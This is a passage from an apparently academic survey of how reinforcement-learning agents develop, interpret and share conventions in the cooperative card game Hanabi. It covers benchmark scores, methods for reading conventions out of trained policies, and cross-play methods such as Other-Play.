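The two hand-coded bots swap ranks. A lost game can contain at most 24 successful plays, so FireFlower's drop of 0.81 points means it loses at least 3% of its games. BAD loses at least 1%. FireFlower's losses are consistent with its purpose. It is designed to aim for 25 points, so risking a life can make sense when the alternative is finishing with 23.

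BAD leads under either rule, but the previous section gave a reason for caution about its score: BAD's software guarantees that the partner understands every signal. Foerster and colleagues also trained two ordinary recurrent networks by an actor-critic method like ACHA's. These networks received probabilities for each card based on the hints and the cards in view, but they had to learn from experience what else a partner's action implied. Counting the cards played, they averaged 23.62 and 23.92, both above FireFlower's 23.37. (The second figure resembles BAD's score under the stricter rule, but the two are not comparable.)

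These networks are better evidence than BAD that training on the score can teach players both to give signals and to read them. Their margin over FireFlower is less convincing, because FireFlower had a perfect score in 52.6% of its games, compared with 36.5% and 47.5% for the two networks, and perfect scores were the standard its creator had in mind. Only BAD had a higher rate, at 58.6%.

### Low scores with more than one explanation

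ACHA may have scored only 16.80 with five players because its training got stuck, rather than because the program was unable to develop good conventions for a larger team. Bard and colleagues turned off the automatic adjustment of settings and trained 50 separate two-player runs with the same program, settings and rules. About a third of the runs scored below 15 points and seemed to have stopped improving, while the ten best all reached at least 20. The weak runs had become stuck in a local optimum, where no small change to the policy raises the score even though a much better policy exists.

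ACHA's averages in the benchmark are similarly irregular. Its four-player teams scored more than a point higher than its three-player teams, which is hard to explain by the game's difficulty. The training curves had levelled off for two, three and five players, and Bard and colleagues think ACHA had reached a local optimum in each of those cases.

Rainbow's network sees the last action but has no memory of earlier ones, which the researchers suggest makes conventions that span several turns harder to learn. They also trained it far less than ACHA. The benchmark cannot separate the effects of memory, training and learning method.

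Grooten and colleagues went further and removed the need for conventions by training three programs on a version of two-player Hanabi in which the players can see their own cards. Players learn nothing from hints in this version and give them only to pass the turn or to use up a token so that someone can discard. One of the programs was PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. After about 2.5 billion turns, PPO averaged 20.66 points over five runs. A simpler policy-gradient method reached 23.72, and the simplest of the three reached 19.09. Foerster and colleagues put the best known score for such open-handed play at about 24.9.

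PPO's average score is almost the same as the 20.64 that Rainbow averaged in the real game, but PPO's players had nothing to communicate. They fell more than four points short because they had not learned to play and discard well. Someone who saw only the score could easily have blamed poor conventions.

The same experiment showed how the scoring rule can slow learning. Early in training, the teams played about five cards before losing their last life, and so scored zero. The number of cards played rose well above five only around the time the teams learned to keep a life, and until then the official score did not reflect any progress.

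### Learned records after BAD

In December 2019 Hu and Foerster introduced SAD, which lets partners see during training what a player would have done without exploring. It set new records for learned policies in games with two, three, four and five players, and it needed less computation and less knowledge of the game than BAD.

Hu and Foerster also helped develop SPARTA, a search method described in *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2020). Search here means extra calculation during the game. The players start from a complete policy, called the blueprint, which can be learned or hand-coded. Before acting, a player simulates many continuations of the game for each possible action and picks the action with the best average result.

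This could confuse partners, who expect actions to have the meanings they have in the blueprint. Grooten and colleagues explain that, to prevent this, every player repeats the others' searches with a random seed the team shared before the game. The players can then tell whether an action came from the blueprint or from a search, and they interpret it accordingly. BAD's players rely on a shared seed in a similar way.

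SPARTA, a search method, improved the best scores for every number of players. The two-player record came from adding it to SAD, a learned policy, while the best results with three, four or five players came from adding it to WTFWThat, a hand-coded bot.

*Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) tried a different kind of search, which briefly continues training the policy for the current position. This raised the two-player record to 24.62, with a perfect score in 75.9% of games. The gain over SPARTA was small in normal Hanabi, probably because the blueprint was already strong, but much larger in a harder variant with fewer hints.

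Simpler learning methods also improved. Yu and colleagues adapted PPO to cooperative games in 2021, and Grooten and colleagues report that this multi-agent PPO came close to the two-player record. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues then used independent PPO, the counterpart of independent Q-learning, in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025). Without search, it averaged 24.51 points with two players, 24.76 with three, 24.59 with four and 24.09 with five.

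These figures are averages over four or five training runs, not the results of the best run. The standard errors are between 0.02 and 0.06 points, so the runs ended with very similar scores. In 2019, by contrast, a third of ACHA's two-player runs failed to reach 15 points. In the five-player game, independent PPO scored over seven points more than ACHA under the same rules, which confirms that ACHA's score was a poor guide to what learning could achieve. A two-player run took about 40 hours on a single graphics processor.

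Ataraxos, a program first built for the board game Stratego, has the highest learned scores (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*). Its Hanabi policy trains by self-play from scratch. A second network then learns from the policy's games to estimate which cards a player is likely to hold. During play, Ataraxos samples possible hands from this network, simulates 10,000 continuations divided equally among the legal actions, and shifts its choice towards the actions that did best. In the paper's 2026 revision, when every player uses this search, teams average 24.65 points with two players, 24.86 with three, 24.85 with four and 24.41 with five.

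### Has learning overtaken the hat codes?

Sokota and colleagues call these results a new state of the art for every number of players, but they compare Ataraxos only with other learned systems. The comparison changes when it includes the hat code with SPARTA, whose scores Grooten and colleagues listed in 2022.

| Players | Learned, no search (Forkel and colleagues, 2025) | Learned, with search (Sokota and colleagues, 2025–26) | Hand-coded |
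|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 24.51 | 24.65 | 22.99 (SmartBot, no search, 2019) |
| Three | 24.76 | 24.86 | 24.83 (WTFWThat with SPARTA, 2022 listing) |
| Four | 24.59 | 24.85 | 24.96 (WTFWThat with SPARTA, 2022 listing) |
| Five | 24.09 | 24.41 | 24.94 (WTFWThat with SPARTA, 2022 listing) |

Learned policies score well above hand-coded bots in two-player games, where hat codes help little. With three players, the learned policies lead by 0.03 points, a small margin but several times the statistical error. With four and five players, the hat-code bots still score higher.

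These differences look smaller than they are because the averages are close to the maximum. No team can average exactly 25, since some deals are impossible to complete, for instance when all the 1s are at the bottom of the deck. The share of perfect games shows the differences more clearly. With three players, Ataraxos gets a perfect score in 89.9% of games, against 85.9% for the hat code with search. With four, the figures are 88.4% and 96.4%. With five, they are 58.1% and 95.5%, so Ataraxos falls short of 25 points about nine times as often.

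Scores without search are more useful for judging whether training produces conventions. Search improves a policy's choices during the game, but it works largely with the conventions the policy already has. Ataraxos's estimates of the hidden cards, for example, come from a network trained on the policy's own games. Search can raise scores considerably. With five players, the Ataraxos policy averages 23.49 on its own, 24.01 when one player searches and 24.41 when all five do. Most of that gain probably comes from using the existing conventions better.

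The ranking is much the same when neither side uses search. With three players, independent PPO scores 24.76, which is higher than WTFWThat's 24.20 in the 2019 benchmark but roughly level with the average of about 24.79 for a later version of the bot. WTFWThat leads by about a quarter of a point with four players and by 0.8 with five.

The gap grows with team size, perhaps because conventions are hard to learn one action at a time. A hat code makes almost no use of a hint's literal content, so a policy cannot learn it in small steps, as it can a simple play hint. The code helps only when the players use the same numbering, and it helps more with each partner who can decode the hint. The scores alone do not confirm this explanation, because a five-player team that averages 24.09 could be using part of such a code or something else.

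WTFWThat is proof that a better five-player protocol exists than the ones these programs have learned, so learned teams are still some way from the best possible play, even though they now beat SmartBot's 2019 five-player average by almost four points.

### What a high score implies

A policy can beat some convention-using bots without having any conventions itself. In two-player Hanabi, WTFWThat relies on a code for nearly everything it does, yet averages only 19.45 points. Hu and colleagues later trained a policy that reads hints only for their grounded information, and it averages 20.92. Rainbow's 20.64 is therefore no evidence that it had learned any conventions.

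Scores of 24 and above are harder to explain without conventions. They exceed those of SmartBot and FireFlower, which play competently with the help of conventions, and are more than three points above the 20.92 scored by the policy limited to grounded information. A team that consistently loses only half a point out of 25 also has to cope with the shortage of hints. This argument is still indirect, because 20.92 is what one training method achieved without conventions, and another method might achieve more. A policy's margin over a bot also doesn't measure how much the policy communicates, since some of the margin may come from better judgement about when to discard or risk a life.

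Even when a high score makes conventions very likely, it does not show what they are. Bard and colleagues found that separate ACHA runs with similar final scores could have very different conventions. Two teams that both average 22 points may use the same hint to mean different things.

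## Reading conventions out of trained policies

Reading a hand-coded bot's code shows what its hints mean. Bard and colleagues list the conventions of one such bot, FireFlower, in an appendix, including discarding the oldest card that no hint has protected. A trained network contains only weights, so an observer has to work out its conventions from how it plays and from its beliefs, if the program records them.

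### Counting the partner's next action

A player in two-player Hanabi chooses among 20 actions: playing or discarding any of five cards, naming any of five colours, or naming any of five ranks. For three Rainbow agents and two ACHA agents, Bard and colleagues calculated how often the partner followed each action with each of the 20 possible replies, P(*a*ₜ₊₁ | *a*ₜ). If a hint carries a message, the replies to it should differ from what the partner does on an average turn.

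The table shows the partner's most frequent reply to each of three hints, for one agent of each kind. Card 1 is the oldest in the hand and card 5 is the newest.

| Hint | Rainbow agent | ACHA agent |
|---|---|---|
| "1" | plays card 5 (54%) | plays card 3 (73%) |
| yellow | discards card 1 (28%) | plays card 2 (94%) |
| green | discards card 1 (22%) | plays card 4 (99%) |

This ACHA agent uses colour hints to indicate card positions. Its partner plays card 2 on only 6% of turns, but almost always plays it after a yellow hint. Blue has the same effect as yellow, and white has the same effect as green. The literal content of the hints can't explain this, because knowing a card's colour seldom shows that it is playable.

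The other ACHA agent uses colour hints to indicate that the partner can probably discard card 4. If it received a green hint from the agent in the table, it might well discard the card it was supposed to play.

Discards may also act as signals. When the ACHA agent in the table discards its own card 4, its partner plays card 2 on 71% of the next turns, even though under the rules the discard reveals almost nothing about the partner's hand. However, both moves could instead be delayed responses to something earlier in the game.

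All the Rainbow agents that the researchers examined behaved similarly. They mostly hinted ranks, usually to indicate that the newest card was playable. For the agent shown above, the partner played its newest card after 43% to 54% of hints for ranks 1 to 4, compared with 17% of turns overall. Rainbow agents hinted colours a quarter to a third as often as ACHA agents, and the researchers found no sign that individual colours had their own meanings.

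Bard and colleagues offer two speculative explanations for this uniformity. Rainbow has no memory, so it has far fewer strategies to choose from. Its training also begins with a lot of random play, during which every team runs out of lives and scores zero. This pulls the estimated value of every action towards zero, so separate runs may in effect start learning from the same point.

Rainbow's rank rule looks less arbitrary, in Burge's sense, than ACHA's colour codes, because separate runs kept producing it. But the ACHA agents show that the game permits other rules, so the uniformity probably comes from Rainbow's design. Other features of training can also lead separate runs to the same rule. Hu and colleagues report that policies consistently use rank hints to mark playable cards when they are trained with the colours shuffled between players, which prevents a code based on particular colours.

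Researchers can make such tables for any policy, and *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) still uses them to interpret Hanabi agents, but they have several limits. They average over every position in which a player took a given action. After a "1" hint, the ACHA agent's partner plays card 3 on 73% of turns and card 1 on 23%, and the table doesn't show why it plays one or the other. The tables also don't record which cards a hint pointed to, so Rainbow's rule could be "play your newest card" or "play the newest card I am pointing to". Some replies need no convention, since every 1 is playable at the start of the game. And because the tables cover a single turn, they miss a warning whose only effect is that the partner keeps a card for the next ten turns.

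A convention can exist even when the table is unreadable. *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* (2022) applied the same method to a game in which one player hints at a target card by choosing another card, and a guesser tries to name the target. In ordinary self-play, each run produced a private language that the researchers could not decipher. Networks designed to use the features of each action fell into two groups. One group matched cards that shared features, almost exactly as a human-compatible policy would, although the networks had never trained on human data. The other group matched cards with as little in common as possible. A person could quickly learn either rule, but the two rules would lead to opposite guesses.

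### How much the players learn from each other's choices

The action tables also leave out what the players believe. BAD's beliefs are easier to study because the program calculates them explicitly. Foerster and colleagues compared three beliefs over the course of BAD's games:

- **The basic belief** uses only the hints about each card and the number of copies still unseen.
- **The self-consistent belief** also allows for the fact that a card in one position can't be in another.
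- **BAD's full belief** adds what the players reveal by choosing one action over another.

The researchers scored each belief by its cross-entropy with the true hand. A belief that gives probability *q* to the actual card has a cross-entropy of −log₂ *q* bits for that card, and they averaged this over the cards. A probability of one half gives 1 bit, one quarter gives 2 bits, and certainty about the right card gives 0. A belief that gives the true card a 1% probability scores 6.6 bits, so a program that made confident but false inferences from its partner's actions would score badly.

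Making the basic belief self-consistent reduced the cross-entropy somewhat, and adding the choice of action reduced it much more. Foerster and colleagues conclude that roughly 40% of the information comes through conventions instead of through grounded information and card counting. They also describe the result as about 40% less uncertainty about the hands, which is not generally the same. A card from a full deck starts with about 4.6 bits of uncertainty. Suppose grounded information reduced this to 2 bits, and conventions then reduced it to 1.2. Conventions would have cut the remaining uncertainty by 40% but supplied only 0.8 of the 3.4 bits learned, or about a quarter. "40% less uncertainty" is the safer reading because comparing the beliefs measures the remaining uncertainty directly.

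On either reading, the players learn a great deal from each other's choices, but some of it may not come from arbitrary agreements. The figure includes everything an action reveals beyond its grounded content, such as the beginner's inference that a partner would not have mentioned a useless card. It also doesn't show which signals carry the information.

The researchers inspected individual games to identify the conventions. The clearest was that a red or yellow hint means the partner's newest card is playable. The partner played that card on its next action after over 80% of such hints. White and blue hints were more weakly associated with discarding, and the partner discarded its newest card after more than 25% of them.

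The red-or-yellow rule is useful because players usually know least about their newest card, and one hint is enough to get it played. When the newest card is neither red nor yellow, the hint refers to it indirectly. Using two colours for one message also lets players send it more often, because the rules do not allow a player to name a colour that the partner doesn't hold. A five-card hand from a full deck contains at least one red card 69% of the time, but a red or a yellow card 93% of the time.

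All the highest-performing agents in the study used two colours to mean "play your newest card". This suggests the convention is a good one, but it isn't clear how many of them discovered it independently. Each training run had a population of 30 agents, and weaker agents periodically copied the weights of stronger ones, so some of the top performers may have inherited the convention from the same ancestor.

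### An expert's reading of BAD

David Wu, who created FireFlower, looked through some of BAD's games and the beliefs it calculated during them. Foerster and colleagues published Wu's comments from an email exchange and described them as anecdotal. Wu often says that there were too few examples to be sure of a rule. Still, unlike the action tables, the comments describe how one signal affects the use of another.

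Red and yellow hints are one example. A player who learns that an older card is red would normally have some reason to play it. Under BAD's protocol, the player responds to the same hint by playing the newest card instead, so the team needs another way to get older red and yellow cards played. Wu thought that BAD had other conventions for this purpose but had not identified them, and there is little evidence that they exist.

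The evidence is better for how BAD protects cards. Its players normally discard their newest card, whereas FireFlower discards the oldest unprotected one. This puts the newest card at risk when it is a 5 or the last remaining copy of a card the team needs. BAD almost always warns the partner at once, either by pointing to the card or by giving a green hint that points elsewhere. All the green hints that Wu remembered concerned 5s, so a green hint may mean specifically that the newest card is a 5. The warnings are so consistent that when a player does almost anything else, the partner infers that its own newest card is safe to discard.

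How much the partner can infer from a missing warning depends on how reliably the players give warnings. Suppose one in five newest cards is dangerous and players never give false warnings. If they warn about 95% of the dangerous cards, the chance that a card without a warning is dangerous falls from 20% to about 1%. If they warn about only half, it falls to 11%, which is too high for the partner to discard comfortably.

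Wu also noticed an exception. If both players know that the partner holds a useless card, such as a copy of one already on the stacks, the partner will discard that card first. The newest card is then in no immediate danger, so players don't rush to protect it, and the partner no longer takes the lack of a warning as a sign that the card is safe. This exception would be hard to explain if the partner had merely picked up a habit of treating unprotected cards as safe.

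This is the best evidence in these studies that learned conventions are interrelated, but the connection comes partly from BAD's belief update. Once training has produced reliable warnings, the update automatically calculates what a missing warning implies. Training on the score still had to establish which card to discard by default, when to protect it and which hints to use as warnings.

Some of BAD's other conventions concern the order of play. When a red or yellow hint pointed to several cards, the partner tended to play them from newest to oldest. When a hint pointed directly to the newest card along with others, the partner more often played from oldest to newest. Wu was not sure what determined the order in every case, but BAD's beliefs always strongly favored one of the two. A hint to an older card sometimes meant that it would become playable after one more card was played. The partner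 could wait for that play and then play the hinted card without another hint.

BAD's conventions were mostly consistent and sensible, which made them easier to follow than Wu expected from a program trained without human examples. Nothing in the training prevents a protocol from changing completely every third turn, for example. The least human feature was that an action sometimes conveyed extra information with no immediate use. In one game, the way the players discarded implied that a particular card in the partner's hand was almost certainly red, although nobody was about to play or discard it. Wu saw fewer cases of this than one might expect. Players often have to play and discard regardless of what their partners hold, and attaching many extra meanings to these actions would leave them too little freedom.

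BAD was strongest early in the game. Wu judged its conventions at that stage far more efficient than the ones people naturally use, though not necessarily better than codes people design deliberately. BAD was also better than people at remembering small inferences and combining them over many turns. By the middle of the game, both players often knew nearly everything relevant about their own hands.

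BAD played less well when the team had few hint tokens left, because it tended to discard to regain a token even when the players could safely have kept playing cards. It also made small mistakes near the end. In one game, both players knew which cards to play and had plenty of hints left, but one gave a needless hint that made the partner's belief about a card less accurate. The partner then discarded a useful 4 instead of playing. Another copy remained in the deck, so the mistake would matter only if that copy were the last card.

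Wu suspects that such late errors reduce the average score too little for training to correct them. If so, BAD's conventions are most dependable where mistakes lose many points, and a rule inferred from the opening may not hold in the last few turns.

### Are the conventions in the policy or in the description?

A sceptic could accept all these observations and still doubt that BAD has conventions. Its network calculates action probabilities and does not contain the sentence "red means play your newest card". Bard and colleagues similarly call a learned policy's conventions a convenient abstraction. The policy may follow a far more complicated rule that happens to match the simple one on most turns.

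The objection has some force because of how people find these rules. Observers notice patterns that resemble conventions they already know, and Wu had written a program full of such conventions. An observer can also keep adding conditions to a rule to account for exceptions until it fits every game seen so far. Even the 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BAD's players play the newest card after other actions, because they mostly play and discard from the newest end of the hand.

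One way to avoid the problem is to build the policy from factors that people already understand. *Instructive artificial intelligence (AI) for human training, assistance, and explainability* (2021) describes a Hanabi agent that uses twelve factors suggested by intermediate players. For each legal action, the agent estimates how much every factor would change, multiplies each change by a weight and adds the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. A list of the factors and weights therefore describes the policy exactly. But because the factors came from people, such an agent provides little evidence about whether conventions arise without human input.

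For other policies, the fact that a convention is an abstraction need not make it an illusion. Human players' guides also leave out exceptions, and nobody concludes that the players have no conventions. A better test is whether the description predicts behaviour that the observer did not use to write it. For the red-or-yellow rule, that would involve three steps:

1. Write down the rule, with any exceptions, and then count how often it holds in a fresh set of games.
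2. Compare its predictions with those of a simpler account that uses only grounded information and the player's usual habits.
3. Set up positions in which the two accounts disagree. For example, give a player a red hint that points to an older card when the newest card is unplayable. The rule predicts that the player will lose a life by playing the newest card, unless other information has already ruled it out.

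Researchers could also use a description that passed these tests to predict what happens when they block part of a protocol. They could first try the same procedure on FireFlower and check the recovered conventions against its written rules.

The most systematic recent work on this is by Fukushima and Puphal, who studied policies trained with off-belief learning. In this method, first-level policies infer only grounded information from past actions, while later-level policies may infer more. For each card played, Fukushima and Puphal compared the probability of failure implied by grounded information with the actual outcome. They sorted the plays by six features, including the partner's last action, the hints the card had received and its position in the hand.

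To guard against overfitting, the researchers formed the categories on half of the games and tested them on the other half. At the fifth level, the categories explained 57% of the variation in how outcomes differed from the literal prediction, compared with 21.5% for five categories the researchers had drawn up by hand. A decision tree with at most four questions per play did as well as the full set of 105 categories.

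An observer's choice of categories can also hide a convention. One of the hand-made categories covered all cards hinted before the previous turn, and these failed only 6.4 percentage points less often than grounded information predicted. But the category included cards whose owners knew only the colour and had waited at least one turn before playing them, and these failed 62 points less often than predicted.

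The 57% is a narrower measure than accuracy at predicting moves, because the categories include only turns on which a player chose to play a card. They don't predict whether a player will play, discard or give a hint. Since level 5's plays rarely fail, most of the variation lies in how risky the cards look on a literal reading of the hints, which depends partly on the same hint history that defines the categories. The result shows where the policy relies on more than grounded information, but it doesn't provide a full set of rules for playing as the policy does.

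Fukushima and Puphal also compared five training runs at each of levels 2 to 5. The runs agreed closely on the most important categories and differed mainly in rare ones, each covering less than 1% of plays. But off-belief learning is designed to make separate runs arrive at the same policy, so we can infer little from this agreement about ordinary self-play. In self-play, even two ACHA agents used colour hints in incompatible ways.

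## Pairing agents that were trained separately

Two agents that use colour hints in incompatible ways should score badly together, and researchers can check this without knowing what any of the hints mean. Suppose that policies A and B each average 23 points when paired with copies of themselves, but only 3 points when paired with each other. Both are competent, and the rules, the deck and the literal content of the hints are the same for every team. The mixed pair must therefore lack something that A shares with its copy and that the rules do not supply.

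For two players, the cross-play score is the average over both seatings:

XP(A, B) = ½ [*J*(A¹, B²) + *J*(B¹, A²)].

Here *J*(A¹, B²) is the average score when A takes the first seat and B the second. Researchers usually put the scores in a table with a row and a column for each agent, so self-play scores lie on the diagonal and cross-play scores everywhere else.

### The 2019 cross-table

Bard and colleagues tested the ten best of their 50 separate ACHA runs and their best Rainbow agent in every pairing at two-player Hanabi, with 1,000 games per pair. Every agent scored at least 20 points when paired with itself. Scores fell sharply with other partners, and some agents scored close to zero with all of them. The standard errors were below 0.09 points, so luck cannot explain the difference.

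The four-player results were similar. Four copies of the same agent played fairly well together, but replacing one of them with a separately trained agent was enough to ruin the team's play.

The scoring rule makes the drop look larger, because a team that plays fifteen cards and then loses its last life scores zero. Bard and colleagues observe that this rule matters little in self-play but considerably among agents trained separately, which misread each other's actions. A pair with an average score near zero almost always ran out of lives, but it may have played several cards first.

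The researchers also tried to pair ACHA with SmartBot. SmartBot crashed in every game because ACHA made moves that SmartBot's code treats as impossible. After simple fixes, the teams scored zero. This result reveals little about ACHA, since SmartBot assumes that every partner follows its rules, but it shows that a written protocol can depend on the partner as heavily as a learned one.

### Rainbow with rule-based partners

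Separate Rainbow runs had all learned to use rank hints in much the same way, so it was possible that Rainbow relied little on conventions and could play with anyone. Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2020) tested this with five new Rainbow agents in *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners*. The agents averaged 18.6 points with themselves and 18.8 with each other, so swapping partners within this group gave no evidence of a convention.

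The researchers then paired the agents with seven rule-based bots. The best Rainbow agent averaged only 4.67 points across the seven. That average includes two bots that score almost nothing with any partner, one that acts at random and one designed to be reckless. The table shows the other five, which act mostly on grounded information.

| Bot | With itself | With the other four bots | With the five Rainbow agents |
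|---|---|---|---|
| IGGI | 15.9 | 12.5 to 16.9 | 3.6 to 4.8 |
| Internal | 10.2 | 11.8 to 13.7 | 2.4 to 3.8 |
| Outer | 13.8 | 11.8 to 15.7 | 4.3 to 7.1 |
| VDB | 16.1 | 13.4 to 17.2 | 6.0 to 8.9 |
| Piers | 16.9 | 13.7 to 17.2 | 7.7 to 8.8 |

The bots cooperate well with each other even though different people designed them, but all of them do much worse with Rainbow. VDB and Piers do best with Rainbow, and they are the only two of the five that will play a card without being certain of it, provided the chance of success is at least 60%. This fits Bard and colleagues' finding that a rank hint in Rainbow's games usually meant the newest card was playable. A bot that waits for certainty gets no benefit from such a hint. The Rainbow agents most likely shared a convention, which swapping partners among themselves could not reveal.

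Other bots were even worse partners. *On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation for ad-hoc Agent Coordination* (2022) reports that a Rainbow agent averaged 22.01 points when paired with itself, but less than one point with either of the bots Holmesbot and Valuebot.

Canaan and colleagues also trained new Rainbow agents, each with one bot as its only partner, then paired each agent with a copy of itself. The agent trained with VDB scored 15.9 with VDB and 1.7 with its copy. The agent trained with IGGI scored 11.0 with IGGI and 0.4 with its copy.

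The researchers suggest that in the second case, the partner learned to trust every hint because IGGI prefers to give hints about playable cards. But IGGI never plays a card on a guess, so the partner could give misleading hints without losing a life and never learned to avoid them. Two copies of the partner would then give each other misleading hints and trust them. If that is right, the partner learned to interpret hints under a convention but not to give hints that follow it, and the first skill was almost useless without the second.

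### Other-Play

An agent's designers may want it to work with strangers. Hu and colleagues call this task zero-shot coordination and illustrate it by changing one payoff in the lever game. Nine levers still pay 1 point if both people choose the same one, but the tenth now pays 0.9. Strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. The tenth lever is the only one that both can single out, so they should choose it and earn 0.9. Agents trained together through ordinary self-play never settle on that lever, because they can always earn the full point.

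Other-Play turns this reasoning into a training method. It starts from the symmetries of the game. A symmetry φ is a one-to-one relabelling of the states, actions and observations that leaves the game unchanged. If *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s*′, then φ must satisfy

*P*(φ(*s*′) | φ(*s*), φ(*a*)) = *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*),

and the rewards and the players' observations must match in the same way. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine equal levers qualifies. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues use the 120 ways of renaming the five colours. The ranks are not interchangeable, because a 1 has to come before a 2 and the deck holds three 1s but only one 5.

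A relabelling also turns one policy into another. If φ swaps red and blue, a policy in which "red" means "play your newest card" becomes one in which "blue" means that. The two do equally well with themselves. Self-play looks for the policy with the highest *J*(π¹, π²). Other-Play instead maximises the average score with a randomly relabelled partner,

E over φ in Φ of *J*(π¹, φ(π²)),

where Φ is the set of all the symmetries.

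In the lever game, let *q* be the probability that a player chooses the 0.9 lever. Relabelling leaves that lever fixed but spreads the partner's other choices evenly over the remaining nine, so the average score is 0.9*q*² + (1 − *q*)²/9, which is highest at *q* = 1. Hu and colleagues ran Other-Play and self-play 30 times each. The Other-Play agents earned 0.9 with both their training partners and separately trained partners. The self-play agents earned 1 in training but failed to coordinate with separately trained partners.

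The two-card game from the theory section shows that Other-Play can eliminate the gain from communicating. Swapping the cards A and B, along with the matching guesses, leaves that game unchanged. But when Other-Play applies the swap to only one of the two players, the term 5(*b* − *a*)(*h* − *g*), which represents that entire gain, changes sign. Averaged over partners with and without the swap, the term cancels and leaves 5 − (*a* + *b*)/2. Because a stranger's y is as likely to mean A as B, the team does best by never sending y, and it scores 5 points instead of 9.5.

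Separately trained agents are easier to pair in Hanabi because hints have literal content. The rule "a colour hint means play the card it points to" stays the same when the colours are relabelled, unlike "red means play your newest card", which depends on a specific colour.

In this training, the software randomly relabels the colours for each player separately at the start of every game. A card that looks red to one player may look green to the other, and the software translates the hints between them. Neither player can give red a special meaning, because the cards one player sees as red appear to the other as each of the five colours equally often.

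Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to SAD. They trained 12 agents with each method, using four network designs and three random seeds per design. Each pair played 10,000 two-player games. Some agents also had the auxiliary task of predicting whether each of their own cards was playable, safe to discard or neither.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
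| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Plain SAD agents lost almost 90% of their score when they changed partners. In one badly matched pair, an agent used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

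Other-Play raised the cross-play score by almost 13 points and reduced the self-play score by only 0.04. SAD's score of 24 points therefore did not depend on codes that give each colour its own meaning, since training found an equally good protocol when relabelling ruled them out. The low cross-play score of plain SAD agents shows that they depended on each other's arbitrary choices, but the game did not require those choices.

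The auxiliary task improved cross-play slightly more than Other-Play did, although it does not address symmetries. Hu and colleagues think it encourages agents to act on grounded information and on predictions they are confident about.

Other researchers have had less success with relabelling. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, added Other-Play to three learning methods, and the average cross-play score fell for all three. SAD's score fell from 14.12 to 11.35. Cross-play scores also depend on the particular set of runs as much as on the method. Plain SAD scored 2.52 in Hu and colleagues' cross-play, 14.12 in Yu and colleagues' and 6.26 in *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022).

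### Conventions that survive relabelling

Relabelling the colours removes only the conventions that treat one colour differently from another. The worst partner among the SAD agents with Other-Play used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". That rule is arbitrary and has little to do with the hint's literal content, but it treats all the colours alike. The best partner in the same group tended to use a colour hint to mean that a card was worth saving, or to prepare for a rank hint that would identify it. When these two agents play together, one may give a colour hint to protect a card, and the other may respond by playing its fifth card.

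Conventions about card positions, such as playing the newest unhinted card in a finesse, also survive.

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is a general problem. In some games, Other-Play's objective has several best policies, which can be incompatible with each other. Hu and colleagues assumed there was only one in their proof that Other-Play is the best method for separate designers to agree on. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this incompatibility could explain the gap of more than eight points that remained between self-play and cross-play when Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to plain SAD. If so, better optimisation would not close the gap.

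They also prove that a shared rule for choosing among the tied policies would solve the problem as Hu and colleagues framed it. But such a rule is itself an arbitrary agreement made in advance, and zero-shot coordination is supposed to work without one.

Separate Other-Play runs can also settle on the same convention, such as pointing out a playable card by its rank. In Cui, Hu and colleagues (2021), *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Other-Play agents with this habit averaged 21.77 points in cross-play. The researchers then trained another agent, Color Bot, with an extra reward for colour hints early in training, so that it would point out playable cards by colour instead. The Other-Play agents averaged 4.05 points with Color Bot. As with Rainbow, the agents could play together because they had the same habits, which became clear when they were paired with an agent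 that had different ones.

With three players, agents from separate runs coordinated less well. Hu and colleagues report in their paper on off-belief learning that Other-Play averaged 23.98 points in self-play but only 17.36 when the three players came from different runs.

### Other ways to make separate runs agree

Unlike Other-Play, K-level reasoning, which comes from behavioural game theory, doesn't require someone to list the symmetries of the game. It starts with a partner that acts at random. The level 1 agent learns the best response to that partner, the level 2 agent learns the best response to level 1, and so on. Random hints carry only grounded information, so the level 1 agent cannot learn to read anything more into them. In principle, separate runs should learn the same policies because they all begin from the same random player.

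Hu and colleagues tried this while developing Other-Play, and after ten levels their agents averaged only about 2 points in cross-play. Cui and colleagues did much better, mainly by changing when each level was trained:

| Two-player Hanabi | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Five levels, one after another | 16.97 | 17.17 |
| Five levels, all at once | 22.29 | 22.14 |
| All at once, plus an agent trained with every level | 23.40 | 23.29 |

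When the levels trained one after another, each had a fixed partner and learned that partner's quirks. The level 5 agent averaged 22.77 points with the level 4 agent it had trained with, but 17.04 with level 4 agents from other runs. When all the levels trained at once, the corresponding scores were 23.47 and 23.16. In that setup, the partner kept changing during training and behaved fairly randomly at first, so an agent could infer less from its actions. So even a method that starts with no conventions can produce private ones if the partner stays fixed for long enough.

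A single training setting can matter just as much. Many policy-gradient programs, including PPO, push the policy towards more random behaviour at each update, and the entropy coefficient sets how strongly. Forkel and colleagues trained independent PPO by ordinary self-play with a coefficient of 0.01 and with a higher one (0.05 for two to four players and 0.08 for five). After training, the agents always took the action to which their policy gave the highest probability.

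| Players | Self-play, low | Cross-play, low | Self-play, high | Cross-play, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| Three | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| Four | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| Five | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

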